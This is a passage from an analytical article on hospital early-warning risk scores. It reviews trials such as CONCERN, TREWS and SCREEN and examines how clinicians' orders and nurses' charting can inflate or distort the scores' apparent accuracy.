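Alerts can also bring patients attention they would otherwise not get. Some defenders of risk scores think this accounts for most of the benefit, and that the benefit depends only loosely on how well a score ranks patients. A score that is often wrong can still send a nurse back to a patient she had judged stable. If the whole team sees the same score, a doctor covering several wards at night knows which patients to ask about first. A shared score can also help a nurse who is already worried. Nurses record their worries throughout the electronic record, but other staff rarely read these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have nothing as visible.

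The invented ward shows how a weaker score could do more good than a stronger one. For any alert,

events averted = correct alerts × share acted on × share of those actions that work

The ward's score gave 60 correct alerts. Staff acted on half of them and a third of those actions worked, so the alerts averted 10 events. Suppose a second score also flags 200 patients but identifies only 40 of the 100 heading for an event, for an AUROC of about 0.61 instead of 0.72. If a nurse phones each alert through to a doctor and staff act on 36 of the 40, the weaker score averts 12 events at the same success rate. Accuracy still limits the benefit, because staff who acted on all of 200 random flags would avert only about seven events.

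### The CONCERN trial

The best evidence for this view comes from a trial of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), a score that a machine-learning model calculates from nurses' records. Every hour, the system gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt their work, and they can open it to see which factors produced the colour.

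Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the score in four hospitals in the northeastern United States between October 2020 and October 2022. They randomly assigned 37 units to display the icon and 37 to continue with usual care, including both ordinary wards and intensive care units. The rules for calling for help stayed the same in both groups, so the trial comes close to testing what the icon itself adds. But staff also had presentations, pocket cards and posters about the score, according to the supplement to the final version, which a journal published in 2025 as *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024). This training may have made them more alert.

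The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. The hazard ratios compare the risk of an event at any given moment in the two groups, so a ratio below 1 means a lower risk with CONCERN.

| First event during the stay | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
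| Cardiac arrest | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.08) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as one fewer death for every 250 patients. Readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly.

Hospital stays were also shorter, but by less than first reported. Rossetti and colleagues reported a reduction of 11.2%, although their own averages (6.6 days against 7.2) imply about 9%. A 2026 correction lowered the estimate to about 4%, according to *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

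The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower. This effect is small, and its size depends heavily on statistical adjustment. By chance, the usual-care group had more intensive care units (12 against 9) and patients with slightly more chronic illness. Adjusting for these and other differences moved the ratio for sepsis from 0.82 to 0.93 but barely changed the ratio for death.

Summaries of the 35.6% reduction leave out that Rossetti and colleagues counted only the first event in each stay. Patients who died after developing sepsis or after an unanticipated transfer to intensive care were therefore not counted among the deaths. The hazard ratios imply about 100 fewer first-event deaths in the CONCERN group than it would have had under usual care. If, in both groups, 15% of the patients with sepsis and 25% of those transferred went on to die, CONCERN would have averted about 93 deaths instead of 100. But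 the relative reduction would be about 15% instead of 36%, because both groups would have had many more deaths than the table lists.

The trial also excluded patients whose doctors had written do-not-resuscitate orders before any of the events in the table. A red icon might lead a doctor to discuss such an order sooner. If that happened often, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the CONCERN group than from the other group, making the score look better than it was.

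### The extra transfers to intensive care

Before the trial, the protocol *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* listed deaths, cardiac arrests and unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the bad outcomes the researchers hoped to reduce. Unanticipated transfers rose by about 25%. A hospital that judged CONCERN by this figure alone would have concluded that it was harming patients.

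Rossetti and colleagues think the transfers helped, because patients who reach intensive care early can get treatment while it can still work. Yin and colleagues consider the number of transfers ambiguous, since a fall can mean that staff prevented deterioration or that they missed it, and a rise can mean that more patients got very ill or that staff noticed sooner. They recommend interpreting transfers together with deaths, cardiac arrests and measures of delay. In CONCERN, the fall in deaths supports the view that the extra transfers helped, but some of those patients may not have needed intensive care. Distinguishing helpful transfers from unnecessary ones would require knowing how ill the extra patients were on arrival and how many survived.

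The transfers also complicate any later check of the score's accuracy. CONCERN's developers trained the model to predict deterioration, which they defined to include transfer to intensive care. When staff transfer a patient because the icon is red, the prediction is self-fulfilling. The transfer may save the patient's life, but it would raise the score's PPV even if it did no good.

More transfers also require more beds. The hazard ratio implies about 100 extra transfers in the CONCERN group, or three per 1,000 stays. A hospital with 20,000 such stays a year could expect about 60 extra transfers. In a summary of the trial, Liu suggests that hospitals increase their intensive care capacity before adopting a score like this one. If the beds were already full, each extra transfer would displace or delay another patient, possibly one with a green icon.

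### TREWS and the alerts that staff confirmed

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, probably has the best reputation of any sepsis alert. Clinicians at five hospitals affiliated with Johns Hopkins used it and recorded whether they agreed that each flagged patient had sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts over two years, most of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At one large health system that used the Epic Sepsis Model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

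The main TREWS study, published in 2022, compared two groups among 6,877 patients with sepsis: those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, and those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for recorded differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the groups, and the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* warns that other differences between the groups may therefore explain some of the result. The commentary nonetheless describes the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, and Scientific American also called it a trial, with results that "suggest TREWS led to earlier sepsis diagnosis and reduced mortality".

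The same figures could appear even if the alert had no effect. For example, staff on well-staffed shifts might answer alerts sooner than staff on overstretched ones, and their flagged patients with sepsis might also do better for reasons unrelated to the alert, such as more frequent checks.

| | Confirmed promptly | Deaths | Not confirmed promptly | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts (12% die) | 400 | 48 | 100 | 12 |
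| Overstretched shifts (20% die) | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| All | 600 | 88 (14.7%) | 400 | 72 (18.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts got a prompt response, even though the alerts helped no one. Comparing patients within each type of shift would remove this difference, but hospital records rarely show how busy nurses were or how closely they were watching their patients.

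How easy a case is to diagnose can bias the comparison in a similar way. A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics for a feverish patient with a known infection can confirm the alert in seconds. A frail patient whose only symptom is confusion is harder to diagnose, so the alert may go unanswered, and the patient may do badly regardless of treatment. The comparison will instead understate the benefit if staff respond fastest to patients who are visibly collapsing, because the group with prompt responses will then include the sickest patients.

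Both groups had TREWS, so even an unbiased comparison would estimate only the benefit of responding quickly once an alert has fired. Hospitals care about the broader benefit of installing TREWS, which depends on how soon staff would have acted without it and on what happened to patients for whom no alert fired.

### Sepsis screening on Saudi wards

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports SCREEN, a large randomised trial of a much simpler alert. The alert fired when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It ran on every trial ward, in five Saudi hospitals, but staff could not see it at first. The wards then switched to visible alerts a few at a time, in random order, until all had switched.

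Critical Care Reviews reports results for 60,055 ward admissions between October 2019 and July 2021. In-hospital mortality was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% with hidden ones, but after adjustment for differences between wards and time periods, visible alerts were associated with 15% fewer deaths.

The adjustment was necessary because the visible alerts came later in the trial, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the patients admitted while alerts were visible, 11.8% had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, so more of them were expected to die. The estimated benefit therefore depends on how well the statistical model separated the pandemic's effect on mortality from that of the alerts.

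The changes in treatment look too small to explain a 15% reduction in deaths. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert and 6.8% when they could not. During their stay, 80.8% of patients with visible alerts started new antibiotics, compared with 72.2% of those with hidden alerts. These differences equal about 330 extra patients given fluids and 370 given antibiotics. The adjusted result implies about 140 deaths averted, so these treatments would have had to save one life for every two or three extra patients treated to explain it. Earlier treatment and closer watching could account for some of the benefit, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it.

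Some outcomes were worse with visible alerts. The odds of starting dialysis or similar treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can trigger, were 30% higher. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest rose from 0.6% to 1.0% of admissions. Yin and colleagues point out that a call is not the same as a confirmed arrest, so part of that rise may reflect staff being readier to call for help. The increase in infections is harder to dismiss, and giving more people antibiotics is a plausible cause.

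### Kidney-injury alerts

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a useful test of whether directing clinicians' attention is enough to help patients, because there is little doubt about the alerts' accuracy. An alert fires when blood creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail, changes enough to meet a standard definition of the condition.

The first randomised trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, assigned 1,201 patients to have an alert and 1,192 to usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for specialists in children's kidney disease, reports no difference between the groups after seven days in a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. Although the alerts gave doctors accurate information about a serious condition, they did not change the number of consultations with kidney specialists or of prescriptions for drugs that can damage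 the kidneys.

In a later trial in six American hospitals, death rates at the non-teaching hospitals were higher among patients with alerts than among those without, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. The paper also notes that in the Pennsylvania trial, surgical patients in the alert group had more dialysis than those outside it. Findings in a few hospitals or one kind of patient can arise by chance, and nobody has established how the alerts would have caused the deaths. Doctors without a kidney specialist nearby may have felt they had to do something, and so given fluids or stopped drugs that the patient needed.

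*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with more specialist consultations, more dialysis and less use of a group of painkillers that can harm the kidneys. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse, but mortality was no lower. Seven of ten non-randomised studies found better outcomes, but the early randomised trials mostly did not, which is another reason for caution about TREWS.

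### One reader instead of two

The MASAI breast-screening trial, described in the previous section, redirected attention by an explicit rule. Two radiologists read the mammograms the software scored as high-risk, and one read those with low or intermediate scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% of examinations went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). For every 100 women, that means about 110 readings instead of the usual 200, which accounts for the trial's 44% reduction in workload.

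Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group, even though no woman's scans had more readers than they would have had in ordinary screening. The improvement probably came from how the radiologists read the scans. A high score may have made them look harder, but the software also gave them decision support, and the trial can't separate the two effects. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that a recall for further tests was also 1.19 times as likely to reveal a cancer as in ordinary screening, without a significant rise in false positives.

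The main worry about using a single reader was that interval cancers would rise, so the researchers designed their comparison to test whether the rate rose by more than a set margin. The rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference that *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes as non-significant. MASAI therefore gives good evidence that using one reader instead of two for most women did no serious harm, but only weak evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

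Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening round. The cancer prevention panel thinks finding them early is a benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some might never have caused harm, and following the women through later rounds would help show how many.

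### What separates successes from failures

A suspicious breast screening scan leads to a biopsy and, if necessary, surgery. Sepsis also has a treatment that staff can start within minutes. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviews a Thai trial in which 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. The alert therefore sped up treatment for only about one patient in twelve. If faster antibiotics lowered those patients' risk of death by five percentage points, mortality in the whole group would fall by only 0.4 points, which few trials could detect.

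No drug treats kidney injury the way antibiotics treat infection, so after an alert doctors still have to work out the cause and decide what to do. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* argues that alerts work better when hospitals combine them with a set list of actions and staff training. It reports fewer deaths after one South American hospital did this, but the study was a before-and-after comparison, which can't rule out other causes.

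Who receives the alert may also matter. CONCERN's icon was visible to every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team. In SCREEN, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team, and the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required a nurse and a doctor to acknowledge it. A third trial, at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, sent deterioration alerts only to the rapid response team. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports that 17.8% of patients with these alerts went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. The trial had only 571 patients. By the standard formula, it could reliably have detected only a very large change, such as a fall from 18% to 10%, so it doesn't establish that the whole team needs to see an alert.

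Extra attention also helps less when patients already get plenty of it. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis of sepsis alerts, found less benefit in intensive care than in emergency departments and ordinary wards, and suggests the reason is that intensive care staff already monitor patients closely. Even on ordinary wards, more checking doesn't guarantee better outcomes. *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* found that when one hospital introduced continuous monitoring, nurses recorded more sets of vital signs, and more complete ones, but patients who later needed intensive care were just as ill when they arrived there.

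People mention staffing more often than any other factor, but the trials provide little evidence about it. An alert can't bring a nurse to the bedside if none is free. Yet CONCERN ran during the pandemic, when the hospitals were short of staff, and fewer patients died. Perhaps knowing whom to see first helps most when there isn't time to see everyone, but that remains a guess because none of these trials assigned wards to different staffing levels.

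The randomised evidence as a whole is much weaker than the CONCERN result alone. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 trials of ward surveillance and found that alerts based on predictive models had no clear effect on deaths. The odds ratio was 1.22, with a range of 0.61 to 2.31 that includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm. This estimate excluded trials that mixed wards with intensive care, including CONCERN. In CoMET, which was included, only some beds had a display of the patient's predicted risk, and clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into those beds. They evidently thought the display was useful, but moving these patients meant that the beds with displays held patients who were more likely to die.

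These trials don't settle whether attention matters more than accuracy. CONCERN's success could also be due to its accuracy, since its developers reported an average AUROC of 0.95 on past records. SCREEN used a much cruder rule, but its benefit is less certain. A direct test would deliver a strong score and a weak one to similar wards in the same way, or deliver one score in two ways. Yin and colleagues found no randomised trial that compared simple rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring with one another.

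## Does the score tell clinicians anything they have not already noticed?

An alert can redirect clinicians' attention only to patients they were not already watching. On the hypothetical ward, the score correctly flagged 60 patients. If staff had already ordered blood tests for 45 of them because those patients looked ill, staff would learn of only 15 from the alerts. The AUROC would be 0.72 whether or not staff had already noticed the 45, because it does not account for what staff knew when the score rose.

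Scores can easily identify a problem later than staff do, because they draw on records that staff create. Besides blood pressures and test results, a patient's record lists every test and drug that someone ordered, and worried doctors order more of both. Models are trained to reduce their errors, so a model will use these orders if they help to predict deterioration. It may then be accurate mainly because staff are already worried.

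### Orders as signs of suspicion

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) calls such entries "clinician-initiated" data. In its example, a doctor who suspects a heart attack in a patient with chest pain orders a test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The order itself shows what the doctor suspects, separately from what the result shows about the patient's heart. A model may learn that patients with troponin orders are more likely to be having a heart attack, but the doctor who placed the order already suspected one.

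The hour of a blood test can predict a patient's survival better than its result, because a doctor who orders a test in the middle of the night is usually already worried about the patient. The paper cites a finding that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to be alive three years later than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual hours.

To find out how well such data predict outcomes on their own, the researchers trained neural networks on billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The bills listed the tests, drugs and services that each patient received on the first day, but no results or vital signs. The models also had basic facts such as age. The researchers compared them with published models that used complete electronic records:

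| Outcome | AUROC from billing records | AUROC from complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough because the published models came from only two hospitals. The billing models were also at a disadvantage because they used data only up to midnight on the first day, while the published models used a full 24 hours. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the billing models had data from only half an hour of care.

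Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with complete records may get much of their accuracy by "looking over clinician's shoulders". Their results show that this is possible but not that it happens, because a model could also reach an AUROC of 0.89 from blood pressures and laboratory results without using any orders. Doctors' suspicions also don't account for all of the 0.89, since age and other facts known at admission provided most of the predictive power. The figures are more useful as a benchmark. If a model predicts death with an AUROC of 0.88, its developer has not yet shown that it adds anything to the information in the bill.

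A model that relies on doctors' orders can also be misleading. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still give a high risk score because of the order. A doctor who trusts the model may then order more tests, and those orders could keep the score high.

### The original Epic model before treatment

The Epic Sepsis Model may have this problem because its first version used antibiotics as a predictor. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The researchers treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the moment of clinical recognition.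 (Lactate builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen.) In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
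| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The PPV in the last row is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so before staff had acted, a flag from this model was no better at finding sepsis than picking patients at random. The choice of cutoff also helps explain why published figures for the model vary so much, from 0.47 to 0.83 according to Tuttle and colleagues.

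When Kamran and colleagues discarded only the scores that followed a blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when they discarded only those that followed an order for fluids. Doctors usually order a blood culture because they suspect an infection, but they order fluids for many reasons. Jenna Wiens, who helped to lead the study, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the team suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

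But the model might also do badly early in a stay because the patient's record holds less data. The typical sepsis patient's record held 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 by the time the patient met the sepsis criteria. To check this, the researchers divided the sepsis patients into five groups by how many orders their records held when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on scores from before treatment than on scores from before the patient met the criteria, though the gap was smaller for patients with more data. The researchers also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cutoff from the sepsis criteria to the start of treatment.

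That second check suggests that the "cribbing" in the university's headline matters less than the fall to 0.47 implies. If the shortage of early data hurt both models equally, it explains about 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, and the Epic model's use of orders explains the other 0.06. The method may also have made early predictions look worse, because the researchers used each patient's highest score before the cutoff. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while other patients typically stayed for 86 hours and so had many more chances to get a high score. This might explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. The cause matters little, though, to a hospital that bought the model as an early warning.

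A developer can miss the problem entirely by measuring how long before the event an alert fires. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, split that interval in two:

warning before the event = warning before recognition + time from recognition to the event

Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 11:00, the alert fires at noon, and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 14:00. The alert came two hours before the patient met the criteria but an hour after the doctor acted. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can have an AUROC of 1 and long warning times even if every alert comes after clinicians have recognized the condition. The usual checks for data leakage would not catch this, because they look for information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction, and the doctor's order was already in the record.

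### The updated Epic model

Epic's second version seems to do much better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, then repeated the calculation using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
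| AUROC before clinical recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before recognition, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The warning times apply only to the 60% of sepsis patients whom the model flagged at the threshold used. At that threshold, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The researchers also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before the blood count that the model needs to give a warning was available.

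These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.47 from Kamran and colleagues, who used a different definition of sepsis. But Wong and colleagues also ran the original model silently on the same patients. The new version did better at all four sites, including on predictions made before clinicians recognized sepsis, so the different definitions don't fully explain the improvement.

However, the new model's alerts were live during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order a culture, the alert necessarily came before "recognition". A hospital may want alerts to have this effect, but it makes it hard to tell how far ahead of unaided staff the model would have been.

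Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the updated model silently during 198,494 visits to nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. Using Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, they found an AUROC of 0.89. The AUROC did not fall when they discarded scores from after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, so they concluded that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognized sepsis.

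This result is weaker than it sounds, because the 0.89 already excluded nearly all the scores that the new cutoff would remove. Under Sepsis-3, the study dated the start of sepsis from a patient's first culture or antibiotic and counted only scores from before that point. Lactate orders played no part in that date, and when the researchers discarded scores from after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. But a measure of precision that rises when sepsis is more common went up from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the cutoff had also changed the mix of patients. Yang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the fall in accuracy at such a cutoff can't measure how much a model depends on clinicians' judgement.

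About 68% of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' study were by people whom the emergency department sent home. Most of them were never likely to have sepsis, and a model gets a high AUROC partly by ranking them below the seriously ill, which staff can do without help. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, and 0.74 among those whom triage staff had put in the most urgent category on arrival. Staff had already sorted these patients once, so the lower figures may be closer to what the model adds. The model still shows some ability to tell these patients apart, and the updated version probably does warn staff about some patients before they suspect sepsis, but an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 overstates how much it adds.

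### A score made from nurses' worry

CONCERN, the score from the large American trial that found fewer deaths, uses clinicians' behaviour on purpose. Most warning scores look for abnormal vital signs. CONCERN instead counts how often nurses record them. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, its inputs in the version before the trial included:

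- how often nurses had recorded heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level in the past 12 hours, and whether they did so at usual or unusual times
- comments that nurses attached to those readings
- scheduled drugs that nurses withheld, and extra drugs that they gave as needed
- how often nurses wrote notes, and whether the notes mentioned problems such as chest pain, confusion or general concern

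A comment on an oxygen reading often means that the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen to hold the reading normal. A score based on the reading alone would not show a problem. In the developers' tests, a red CONCERN score distinguished patients who would have an event 48 hours later from those who would not about as well as high scores on two standard vital-sign scales did for events six hours later.

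The paper states that "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk". Sarah Rossetti, who led the project, says in Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses' data inputs". The nurse who made the extra checks therefore learns little from the score, but a doctor who has not read her notes may learn a lot.

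Yang and colleagues express this with a result from information theory. Let W be the outcome, S the score, B the clinician's existing judgement and V the model's inputs other than clinicians' actions. If those actions reveal nothing about the outcome beyond what B and V already contain, then

I(W; S | V, B) = 0

The left side is how much the score reduces uncertainty about the outcome for someone who already knows both V and B. The score can still reduce uncertainty for someone who knows V but not B, such as the doctor. Real actions may not meet the strict condition. A nurse who charts more often for reasons she couldn't put into words is arguably recording more than her conscious judgement. A score may also combine the worries of several nurses on different shifts, none of whom knows what the others noticed.

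Nurses' behaviour seems to carry information that vital signs lack. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the records of 63,285 intensive care patients. A model that used only how often staff had made each kind of entry predicted death or cardiac arrest with an AUROC of 0.67, the same as a standard score based on vital signs. A model that used both reached 0.71. Its PPV was 26%, compared with 19% for the entry counts alone and 12% for the vital signs alone.

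Some of that gain may have nothing to do with nurses. The standard score added up fixed points, while the combined model could give each vital sign whatever weight worked best. The study also compared patients 12 or more hours before death or cardiac arrest with patients the same length of time before discharge. Staff often check patients less before discharge because they are nearly well. A ward nurse doesn't know in advance who is about to go home, so can't make the same comparison.

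### If staff wait for the score

A score based on staff vigilance, such as CONCERN, is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. CONCERN could stop predicting outcomes simply because nurses no longer do what it measures, without any benefit to patients.

Suppose the invented ward's score flags the 200 patients whom nurses check more often than the schedule requires, 60 of whom are heading for an event. The hospital then displays the score, and nurses begin to wait for a flag before making extra checks. If they make half as many unprompted extra checks, and the drop is the same for all kinds of patient, the figures change like this:

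| | Before nurses rely on the score | Half the extra checks gone | All the extra checks gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Flagged patients heading for an event | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| PPV | 30% | 30% | – |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A hospital that tracked only PPV would notice nothing until the flags had almost stopped. Relying on CONCERN is also riskier than relying on a score that uses vital signs. If a nurse pays less attention because a score is running, a vital-sign score can still change with the next scheduled blood pressure reading. CONCERN would lose part of its input when her attention dropped, so both safeguards would weaken at the same time.

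The opposite feedback is possible too. If a red icon leads nurses to check a patient every hour, the extra entries could keep the icon red for hours after the patient has recovered. Nurses might also learn that more charting turns the icon red, and chart more when they want a doctor to come. That would be gaming the score, in Goodhart's sense, although a nurse who does it because she is worried is using the system roughly as its designers intended.

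Some of CONCERN's inputs are more likely than others to change if nurses start waiting for the score. A nurse who withholds a blood pressure drug because the patient's pressure is already low has no reason to wait for an icon, and neither does one who writes a comment to warn a doctor. Extra checks at unusual hours are easier to postpone, especially on a busy shift. Nurses must also record vital signs on a schedule, but these routine entries reveal little of the worry that the score is meant to detect.

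No known study has measured whether nurses' charting changed after CONCERN went live. Deaths fell during its trial, which makes a complete loss of the signal unlikely but doesn't rule out a gradual weakening. When the developers showed a prototype to 17 nurses and six doctors in simulated cases, some worried that staff would come to depend on the system and spend less time with patients.

Evidence from other warning systems is only suggestive. The protocol *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* describes a study on the wards of four British hospitals. The researchers expected a new electronic score to change how often nurses recorded vital signs. *Setting the Next Vital Sign Observation Interval as a Learning Objective* notes that electronic versions of a standard warning score can make observations more timely. More timely observations are probably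 good for patients, but they could also make a nurse's charting a less reliable sign of how worried she is.

Researchers could answer much of this question from the CONCERN trial's records. They could count unscheduled checks each month on units with and without the icon. They could also calculate the score for both groups and test whether it predicted events less well where staff could see it.

### When a flag changes what gets recorded

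Clinicians' attention also affects which events are recorded. The Sepsis-3 definition requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer that an infection was suspected if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats for infection therefore doesn't count as having it. If a flag leads a doctor to order a culture and start antibiotics, the patient is more likely to count as a case, whether or not they have sepsis.

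Suppose staff on the invented ward normally record 70% of events. After the alerts go live, patients are no more or less ill than before, but staff look harder at the flagged ones and record 95% of the events in that group.

| | Same recording for everyone | More recording among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Events among flagged patients | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded events among flagged patients | 42 | 57 |
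| Recorded events among unflagged patients | 28 | 28 |
| PPV | 21% | 28.5% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The score now looks more accurate, but the ward looks less safe because its recorded events have risen from 70 to 85. A hospital could easily conclude that the product is good and that its staff are to blame for the extra events.

Better recording can also hide prevention. If the alerts avert 10 of the 60 events among flagged patients, staff will record about 48 of the remaining 50, which is more than the 42 they recorded before. If the alerts avert about 16, the two effects cancel and the ward records 70 events again. PPV, sensitivity, AUROC and calibration all return to their old values. Steady calibration is normally evidence that a score has prevented nothing on balance, but not if staff have also become better at finding events.

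Death rates among recorded cases can mislead in the same way. Suppose 14 of the ward's patients with recorded sepsis die in the period before the alerts go live, and 14 die in the period after. If recorded cases rise from 70 to 85, the death rate falls from 20% to 16%, although no one has been saved. A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to identify patients with milder cases, who were less likely to die anyway.

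Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have changed when doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and so inflated the updated model's accuracy. They give two reasons to think the effect was small. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly when the new model replaced the old one, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old model. But the rate could also have stayed steady because better recording added about as many cases as prevention removed. The old alerts make a sudden change less likely, but they are not much reassurance because they may have been affecting doctors' orders for years.

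Changing the definition of sepsis can change the apparent number of cases more than any alert would. In the nine hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, 5,832 visits involved sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the definition that US health officials use for surveillance, and 2,366 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. The model's AUROC was highest, at 0.94, under the quality reporting definition. That definition dates sepsis from abnormal readings and organ failure instead of from a doctor's order, so the model's accuracy can't be due only to predicting what doctors will order, although the definition still depends on someone ordering the blood tests that reveal organ failure.

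### Testing whether an alert came first

To find out whether a score flags deterioration before staff notice it, an evaluator needs to know when the deterioration first became noticeable. Yang and colleagues propose asking people who don't know what happened next. In their example, experienced reviewers judge whether a patient is still recovering as expected three days after pancreatic surgery. They see only what was available at 6:00 that morning, such as drain volumes and laboratory results, without the model's score. The sample includes patients who recovered without complications.

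The framework then has three tests:

1. Can reviewers agree, from the record at each hour, on whether a patient has departed from the expected course?
2. Does the score distinguish patients who have departed from it from those who have not, and how many false alerts does it produce?
3. Does the alert come before the first sign that staff had recognised the problem?

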